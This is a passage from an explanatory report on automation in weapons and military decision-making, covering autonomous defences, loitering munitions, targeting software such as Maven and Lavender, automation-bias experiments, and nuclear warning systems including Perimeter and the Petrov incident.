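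The Forge, an Australian military education site, blames Aegis for the misidentification, but the recordings contradict this. The system's design still contributed to the error, because the large screens did not show altitude and the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether the aircraft was rising. Ding therefore includes the Vincennes incident among accidents caused partly by software choices.

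The Patriot crew accepted a wrong label from the computer, and a rule to distrust it might have saved the Tornado. The officers on the Vincennes overrode correct data, so a rule to trust the computer would have saved the airliner. In both cases a person made the final decision, and the outcome depended on whether that person had independent information and enough time to use it. The problem has persisted despite newer equipment. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy jet returning to its carrier. Both aviators ejected and survived.

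The Forge uses Flight 655 to argue that errors of this kind escalate conflicts, because the other side takes them for deliberate attacks. Iran's leaders did take the shootdown for a deliberate attack. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Yet about two weeks later Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. So although the case is good evidence that an accident can look like an attack, it is poor evidence that such accidents escalate conflicts.

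### Weapons with nobody watching the shot

Some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire a small charge at it. SIPRI found 17 models, all designed to do this without human involvement. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres. The crew can switch the system off but cannot decide whether it takes a particular shot. There is good evidence that these systems can fire on their own, but little evidence about how safe they are. Israel's Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but few armies had used such systems in combat by the time of SIPRI's survey.

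A sea mine is simpler and remains active for much longer. The oldest type explodes on contact, and later types respond to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. The American Captor mine waited in deep water and released a torpedo when its sensors detected a sound that matched a submarine's. Mines select targets in the sense that only some ships set them off, but the Department of Defense excludes them from its directive on autonomous weapons.

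Even weapons as simple as mines can widen a conflict. In April 1988 an Iranian contact mine of a 1908 design nearly sank the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Persian Gulf. Four days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms and sank an Iranian frigate. The mine had exploded automatically, but Iran had chosen to lay it and the United States chose to retaliate.

### The Harpy and other weapons that search

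The Harpy, an Israeli drone built to destroy radars, circles over an area its operators have chosen and searches for radar signals. When it detects one that matches its stored list, it dives into the source and explodes without anyone approving the attack. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours and move on to secondary targets if it cannot find its preferred ones.

The large majority of loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, are operated by remote control. In 2017 SIPRI identified only four in service that could find and attack targets alone, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The last three can also wait for an operator's approval, and their automatic mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences. The ability to attack alone is better documented than its use in battle. Azerbaijan, for example, reportedly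 kept a person in control when it struck six Armenian targets with the Harop in April 2016.

Claims about how well a weapon distinguishes targets often come from its maker. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles, and reportedly uses radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. Kongsberg, the Norwegian maker of the Naval Strike Missile, says the chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero. SIPRI, however, reports that recognition software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose sharply in bad weather or cluttered terrain.

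Germany, Britain and the United States each began developing loitering weapons that would attack on their own, then cancelled them. The reasons included cost, technical problems and unease about letting a weapon choose its targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to field a weapon it could not control at all times.

### The last stage of an attack in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine created a different demand for autonomy. A pilot steers by a video link, which often fails in the last few hundred metres because the drone drops behind trees or houses or comes within range of a jammer. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. The software then finds the same pattern in each new video frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

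The pilot has chosen the target, so the weapon has much less freedom than a Harpy. It might well fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon on the Geneva chair's interpretation. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle or if the software switches to a similar object beside it.

Both sides in Ukraine use this kind of guidance, but how much it helps is less certain. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Such a large gain probably depends on the target, the weather and the amount of jamming.

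In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had found and attacked targets without an operator, on a small scale. Outsiders can hardly check this from the wreckage. Jamming gives both Ukraine and Russia a reason to develop such drones. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects that as defences against drones improve, weapons that rely on an operator will become less effective and the need for fully autonomous ones more urgent.

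### How many such weapons exist

SIPRI's 2017 survey covered 381 military systems with autonomous functions, of which 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting. It found that 49 of those could attack without direct human involvement, mostly defences for ships, bases and vehicles. A person made the decision to fire in another 50, and for 31 more, public sources did not make clear whether a person did. At least 89 countries owned automatic air defences.

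These figures are out of date, and they were too low even at the time because SIPRI left out guided missiles and did not try to cover every country. No newer count on the same basis is available. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a survey by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reports that the leading producers used to be the United States, Western Europe, Israel and South Korea, but that companies in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have since become more prominent.

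### Why the harm has stayed limited

Automatic weapons have killed friendly forces and bystanders, but none has set off a wider war, partly because of how armed forces have used them. A Phalanx gun covers a small circle around its own ship, and almost everything that flies into that circle at missile speed is a missile. Destroying a missile kills nobody on the other side, so the attacker has no new loss to avenge. The crew is close by, knows what else is in the area, and can switch the gun to automatic for just a few minutes.

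The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a gun turret that detects people up to three kilometres away, to fire by itself. Customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company told a reporter that every customer used this mode.

The Patriot losses show how quickly such protection weakens with range. A battery that can hit aircraft tens of kilometres away shares its airspace with many aircraft that pose no threat, and its software has to distinguish these from hostile ones. A weapon that searches a district for hours has to make the same distinction for every vehicle it passes, usually without a nearby crew who know the area.

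Suppose recognition software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. A weapon that examines 50 civilian vehicles has about a 5 per cent chance of making at least one false match. If an army sends 300 such weapons, they examine 15,000 vehicles and make about 15 false matches, each of which can lead to an attack. The result could be worse because all 300 run the same software. If a local type of lorry resembles a missile launcher, they will all tend to make the same mistake on the same day, and the other side may well interpret the strikes as a coordinated attack on civilians.

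Supervision also fails as the number of weapons grows. An operator who spends ten seconds on each of 300 weapons needs 50 minutes to check them all once. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, one person supervised 13 boats that together surrounded and harassed a vessel. This arrangement may be workable for 13 boats that do not shoot, but it is much harder with hundreds of armed drones that each need a decision within the same minute.

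The Harpy also attacks a different type of target. Air defence radars stand on the enemy's territory and have people working near them, and some may also supply data to a nuclear warning system, like the coastal radar in the earlier example of inadvertent escalation. The Belfer Center expects American leaders to recognise this risk. It thinks that if China blockaded Taiwan, they would probably restrict autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines. But mines can also lead to escalation, as the case of the Samuel B. Roberts showed.

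### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now organising to use autonomous and robotic systems in large numbers. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in June 2026. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, it would have "service-like authorities" to speed adoption of these systems across the armed forces. Hegseth cited Ukraine as proof that the ability to adapt matters more than any one type of drone.

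*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the latest schedule, from a memo dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange" by making an enemy spend more on stopping each weapon than the weapon cost. The obvious way to do that is to use large numbers of cheap weapons.

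A command devoted to drones can still leave people in control of the use of force. Many of the drones will have pilots, and Pentagon policy still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to revise that policy. But once an army buys thousands of drones, the shortage of pilots and the threat of jamming both favour more autonomy. SCSP (2025), a Washington think tank that urges the Pentagon to move faster on autonomy, accepts that people will be less and less able to intervene once autonomous weapons are in action.

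The command needs a new law and may still fail in Congress. Critics in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* objected to the Senate's version, arguing that it would duplicate existing offices and become a lobby for its own weapons. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up money depended on a separate budget bill whose passage was in doubt. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* found little assurance of support in the annual defence bill either. But the officials in charge wrote in the November memo that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act, so parts of the project could go ahead without a new law.

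## Targeting software and the weakening of human approval

Many armed forces keep a person in charge of each strike but use decision-support software to find possible targets, rank them and propose a weapon for each. An officer then approves or rejects the proposal. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons hardly covers such software. As with the Patriot and the Vincennes, the officer's approval prevents mistakes only if the officer has independent information and time to use it.

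### How Maven turns data into proposed strikes

The best-documented program of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video that drones were sending back. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the current version, the Maven Smart System. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the system combines more than 150 data inputs.

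In outline, targeting software first converts every incoming report to a common format with a position and a time. An image-recognition model searches the pictures and gives each object a label and a confidence score, such as "missile launcher, 60 per cent". The software then joins reports that seem to concern the same object. It also compares each position with databases of known military sites and of protected sites such as hospitals. If one of those databases is out of date, the error can affect every later step.

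The software then ranks the targets. The Pentagon has not published Maven's method, but a made-up example shows how a ranking can leave out uncertainty. Suppose commanders give a launcher a value of 10 and a radar a value of 6, and the software multiplies value by confidence. A launcher identified with 60 per cent confidence scores 6, while a radar identified with 95 per cent confidence scores 5.7, so the launcher ranks first. An officer who sees only the ranked list does not learn that the first entry has a four-in-ten chance of being something else. Finally, the software searches for aircraft or missiles within range and proposes a strike.

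*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates programs that help military staff observe the battlefield from programs that suggest what to do, and puts Maven in the second group. An officer can reject a suggestion, but it still determines which options they compare.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Katrina Manson for Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that a person checks every step that involves AI. Her command had used Maven to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. It had also tried software that proposed the order of attack and the best weapon, but which often did worse than people. Manson reported that soldiers of the army's 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the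 time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has presumably improved since.

By 2026 Maven had a larger role. It generated and prioritised targets in the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly while people decided what to attack and when. Both accounts can be true, since a person can make the final decision about a list of targets that a program generated.

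### Lavender and the Israeli army's denial

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a targeting program that scores people instead of objects. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had used it said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had learned from data on known militants and looked for people with similar habits, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. Commanders chose the cut-off score, and a lower one produced more targets.

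According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. A second program sent an alert when a marked man entered his home, where a bomb could also kill his family.

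If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there, and checking their sex would have removed only the women among them. At 20 seconds a name, ten officers working eight hours a day could have checked the whole list in three days.

The Israeli army rejected this account, saying that it used no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. A few days later, however, the Guardian reported on footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel explained how his unit had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown Hamas members from a list of known ones. He added that people made the decisions. His lecture is good evidence that the army has had such software,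 whatever its name. The 20-second checks and the figure of 37,000 come from officers whose testimony the army contradicts, and no outside body has been able to inspect the records.

### How approval becomes nominal

In a hypothetical headquarters, ten officers working eight-hour shifts without breaks have 4,800 working minutes a day between them. If software sends them 1,000 proposals a day, they have 4.8 minutes for each. If it sends 10,000, they have just under 29 seconds.

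Suppose a careful check takes 30 minutes, because the officer has to find a recent image, look up who uses the building and estimate how many people are inside. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts can then check 160 proposals a day. If there are 1,000 proposals, the other 840 must either wait or be approved after only a glance.

The number of mistakes can also grow faster than the number of proposals. Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong. With 4.8 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals, the officers might catch 60 of the 100 wrong ones and approve 40. With 29 seconds for each of 10,000 proposals, they might catch only 100 of the 1,000 wrong ones and approve 900. Ten times as many proposals would then lead to more than 22 times as many wrong strikes, even though a person approved every one.

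Emelia Probasco, an analyst at Georgetown University, reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the 18th Airborne Corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With Maven, about 20 people could do work that took more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If those 20 shared the 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss a burnt-out lorry, but it is very little time to determine whether a family lives above a workshop.

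In the war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with a Pentagon review, who said Maven did in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take staff hours. Outsiders cannot calculate the time spent on each target because they do not know how many people checked the list or how long before the war the checking began.

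Targeting software does not have to shorten human checks on targets. If it saves a staff five hours of typing and sorting, the commander can use those hours to examine the same 50 targets more closely or to add 500 more. The pressure to act before the opponent does, which is one of the main reasons for automating, encourages commanders to add targets.

### Experiments on automation bias

Besides lacking time, people check less when a machine has already given them an answer. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm, from commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

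*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Students in a simple flight simulator had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the correct reading was on the screen.

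Students in a laboratory have little at stake, and this computer was much simpler than Maven. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) came closer to a military task, with a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants practised telling their own side's aircraft from an enemy's, then judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, most participants received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

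Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so they must have switched more often than that when the advice contradicted them. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little, and 16 per cent among those with the most. People who had done badly in the practice rounds also switched more. Participants followed a human analyst with extensive training more than any other adviser.

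The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake, and the rates measure how far people relied on the advice and only indirectly how often it misled them. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that nothing suggests they would do it differently from the public. That argument is doubtful for officers who have trained on the task for months, and Horowitz and Kahn recommend studying people who work in national security.

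Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied decisions with higher imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

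Expertise reduces people's tendency to defer to automated advice but does not eliminate it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings they were told came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists still reached the right answer 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for inexperienced ones. When the rating was correct, both groups were right in about 80 per cent of cases. Military targeting may well produce a similar pattern, but nobody has published an equally well-controlled test with serving targeting officers.

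### Training and second reviewers

Having a second person check each proposal helps most when the two reviewers work independently. If each then misses 40 per cent of the errors, together they miss only 16 per cent. When both rely on the same screen, they tend to miss the same errors, so the second check adds little.

Skitka and her colleagues tested this remedy in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Crews of two made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Trained participants were more willing to question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompted them to look when the computer gave no instruction. In a separate experiment the same year, the researchers found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would have to justify their overall performance or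 the accuracy of their decisions.

More recent evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on half the cases. That group scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for doctors who received only correct advice. Twenty hours of training was therefore not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice, though the trial cannot show whether the training helped because it did not include untrained doctors.

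A second reviewer probably helps most when given different information, such as a fresh image or a list of schools that did not pass through the targeting program. These checks take time, and a commander who wants 1,000 decisions an hour has little of it.

### Mistakes people make without software

Defenders of targeting software reply that unaided people make terrible mistakes too, especially when tired or afraid. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, described the findings of the military inquiry that November. The crew had taken off early, without a proper briefing or the list of protected sites. When their targeting system pointed to an empty field, they searched by eye for a building that matched a verbal description and settled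 on the hospital. Later the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew ignored it. Just before firing they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match.

A simple program could have compared those coordinates with the list in less than a second. Such checks are the strongest case for software in targeting, and they need no machine learning. People also tend to interpret new evidence as support for what they already believe. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its commanders spent hours following an aid worker's car in Kabul, mistook him for a bomber, and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The air force general who reviewed the strike blamed this tendency, known as confirmation bias.

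Present systems may not save lives. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes claims that Maven made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths is only limited evidence that AI caused harm, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017 and the number of strikes then increased sharply. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without the software, but no military has published one.

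Software seems most likely to help as an extra check on a human decision, as it could have done in Kunduz. When the software makes the first proposal, a person has to check it, and the experiments suggest that people do this poorly.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

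No official finding published so far establishes what part software played in the strike. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released a report by mid-October, when it said the inquiry was continuing. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the elections. The published conclusions of a United Nations fact-finding mission also leave the role of software open. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

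Public knowledge of the software comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unreleased inquiry. They said the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that analysts had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated entries. No one from the teams that work to limit civilian harm reviewed the site.

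Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself. If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error, meaning that nobody looked for a mistake because the program had not flagged one. This account still rests on anonymous sources. According to Zee News, Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the matter said they had already found some.

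### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, while that inquiry was under way, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedure the American services use to decide together what to attack. The Pentagon has not released the text, but Bloomberg journalists reviewed it, and NDTV carries their report. A new chapter on the future describes a change from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that faster warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

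The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. An appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tool they use.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice, while the new chapter describes a possible future. However, the official did not explain which decisions count as critical, and the quoted passages do not make clear whether the "actions" an AI might initiate include firing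 a weapon or only tasks such as sending a drone to take another picture.

If they do include firing, the change would let strikes go ahead unchecked when officers fall behind. In the earlier example, ten officers could carefully check 160 of 1,000 proposals a day. As long as a strike needs their approval, they can leave the other 840 waiting, though this means losing some real targets. If they only monitor, those 840 strikes go ahead unless someone stops them.

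## Nuclear warning, launch orders and automatic retaliation

Nuclear-armed states have automated many of the steps around a launch, but nearly all of them leave the launch decision to one person. Machines detect an incoming missile, calculate where it will land and transmit the order to the crews who fire back. People judge whether the warning is real and decide how to respond, but like the crew of a warship under attack, they have only the time left after the other steps.

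### From satellite to silo

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The American government keeps its exact procedure secret, so the times below are rough estimates that match accounts from former officers and officials.

| Minutes after launch | Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites see the missile's exhaust | Automated |
| 1–2 | Computers count the missiles and estimate where they will land | Automated |
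| 2–5 | Warning officers check the sensors and report how far they trust the alarm | People |
| 5–10 | Ground radars pick up the missiles while commanders confer and brief the president | Automated detection, human assessment |
| 10–22 | The president decides | One person |
| 22–25 | A command centre sends a coded order, and missile crews check it and turn their keys | People, with automated transmission |
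| From 25 | American missiles leave their silos and steer to stored targets | Automated |
| 30 | The first Russian warheads land | Automated |

In this outline the president has about 12 minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 12 minutes or less, which would leave the president no time unless officers skipped steps. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Klare (2020) warns in *‘Skynet’ Revisited* that some newer missiles could arrive within five minutes and might carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so officers would also have to guess which.

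The US president does not need anyone's agreement to order the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every nuclear-armed state gives this authority to a single head of state.

The deadline at minute 22 applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles on warning, before they can be destroyed. Submarines at sea can wait for days. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review states that the United States can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so. A president could therefore let the deadline pass and still retaliate, at the risk of losing about 400 silo missiles.

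Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet planners never relied on launch on warning. They built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, an approach they called a deep second strike.

### Perimeter

A country can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack only if someone survives to order it. Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles, fired from nearby submarines, could kill them within minutes. Their engineers therefore built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985.

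Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, later described how it works. The system is normally half dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors sensors for the tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure that nuclear explosions cause. If these indicate that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. If the links are dead, it transfers the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

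These officers would fire command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. As the rockets cross the country, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. They can do this even if explosions have destroyed the cables and antennas on the ground. Soviet engineers flew seven test rockets between 1979 and 1986, and six fully succeeded.

Witnesses disagree about the officers' role. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all missiles automatically even if every commander was dead. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on strategy, said the same year that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said in 1993 that engineers had designed the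 automatic version but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice. The American researcher Bruce Blair described the system as automated in 1993 but as "semi-automatic" by 2007. According to the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject, three officers in the bunker would have had to decide whether to launch.

The version with officers is more likely. It comes from a man who worked on the system, and it would explain the contradictions. If leaders refused to build a fully automatic design, some witnesses may have been describing that design and others the system that entered service. Outsiders have seen no documents that would settle the matter, and Russia may have changed Perimeter since. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system still worked. Klare cites Russian media accounts that it now uses some form of AI, but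 nobody outside Russia can check them.

Yarynich saw Perimeter as a safeguard against hasty decisions. A leader who doubts a warning can switch the system on and wait, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival. This is one of the best arguments that automation can stabilize a crisis, since it removes a reason to launch on warning. The safeguard works only if the leader trusts the system. If a nuclear accident happened while Perimeter was on and communications were down, the launch decision could fall to officers with no contact with Moscow and little to go on besides the system's report, much like the Patriot crew in Kuwait. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could not deter an attack on the leadership.

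*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls Perimeter a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If the bunker officers made the final launch decision, Perimeter is a better precedent for delegating that decision to people. The point about weaker states does fit North Korea, where a 2022 law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike.

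### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a full-scale Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer, and that the warning system then sent the simulated attack across the nuclear command network. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

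Officers then checked the warning against sensor data. Radar sites had detected no missiles, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed any either, so commanders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm at the time, and some officers had doubted the warning from the start. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote afterwards that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them.

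The false alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed computer chip that cost 46 cents. To test its links, NORAD's computer constantly sent messages listing zero incoming missiles. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. Screens showed attacks that grew and vanished without pattern, and different headquarters saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers at NORAD checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

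The same fault caused another alarm three days later. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews again started their engines. This time officers stopped the process before it reached a formal conference of senior commanders, and the president's airborne command post did not move.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the former CIA director Robert Gates on a call at three in the morning, in which a military assistant told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, dates the call to November 1979 and reports that Brzezinski was about to ring the president when he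 learned that the alarm was false. Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980 and puts the number of missiles at 2,200. The later date seems more likely, because a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily have produced 2,200.

The nonsensical numbers displayed in 1980 helped to expose the fault. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally cannot tell how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain its assessment is correct. If such a system had combined all the incoming data and displayed only "attack likely, 90 per cent", the officers would not have seen that the screens disagreed and might have had less reason to call NORAD.

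### What Petrov's decision proves

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the new Soviet warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations between the two countries were tense. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Europe and that NATO was preparing a military exercise. Soviet forces had also shot down a South Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people on board.

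Petrov could not inspect the satellite's error directly. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it could not see beyond the horizon, so this was weak evidence in the first minutes. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the system. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the warning system's programs, and adds that the system entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. He judged the warning to be false, and no missile arrived. Accounts differ on whether he reported it to his superiors at once or waited.

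People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but his job was to report warnings, and political leaders would have decided how to respond. Blair and Podvig disagree about whether a different report from him would have led to war, and nobody can test either view. Blair believed that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig thinks Petrov made the right call but that a different one would probably not have caused a war, because Soviet forces planned to strike back only after absorbing an attack, and several layers of officers above Petrov would also have assessed the warning.

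Petrov's case proves that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence warning, given a few minutes and some knowledge of how the machine fails. It is weak evidence that people usually will, because Petrov knew the software unusually well, and in the experiments on automation bias people with less expertise tended to follow wrong advice more often.

Klare goes too far in concluding that machines are incapable of such doubts. A program would not have reported an attack that night either if it had required radar confirmation or had a rule that a real first strike involves hundreds of missiles. Petrov's advantage was that he could apply knowledge nobody had written into the system. But his assumption that a real attack would be large could have misled him on another night. The 1979 training tape simulated a full-scale attack, which would have given an officer with that assumption a reason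 to think it was real.

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

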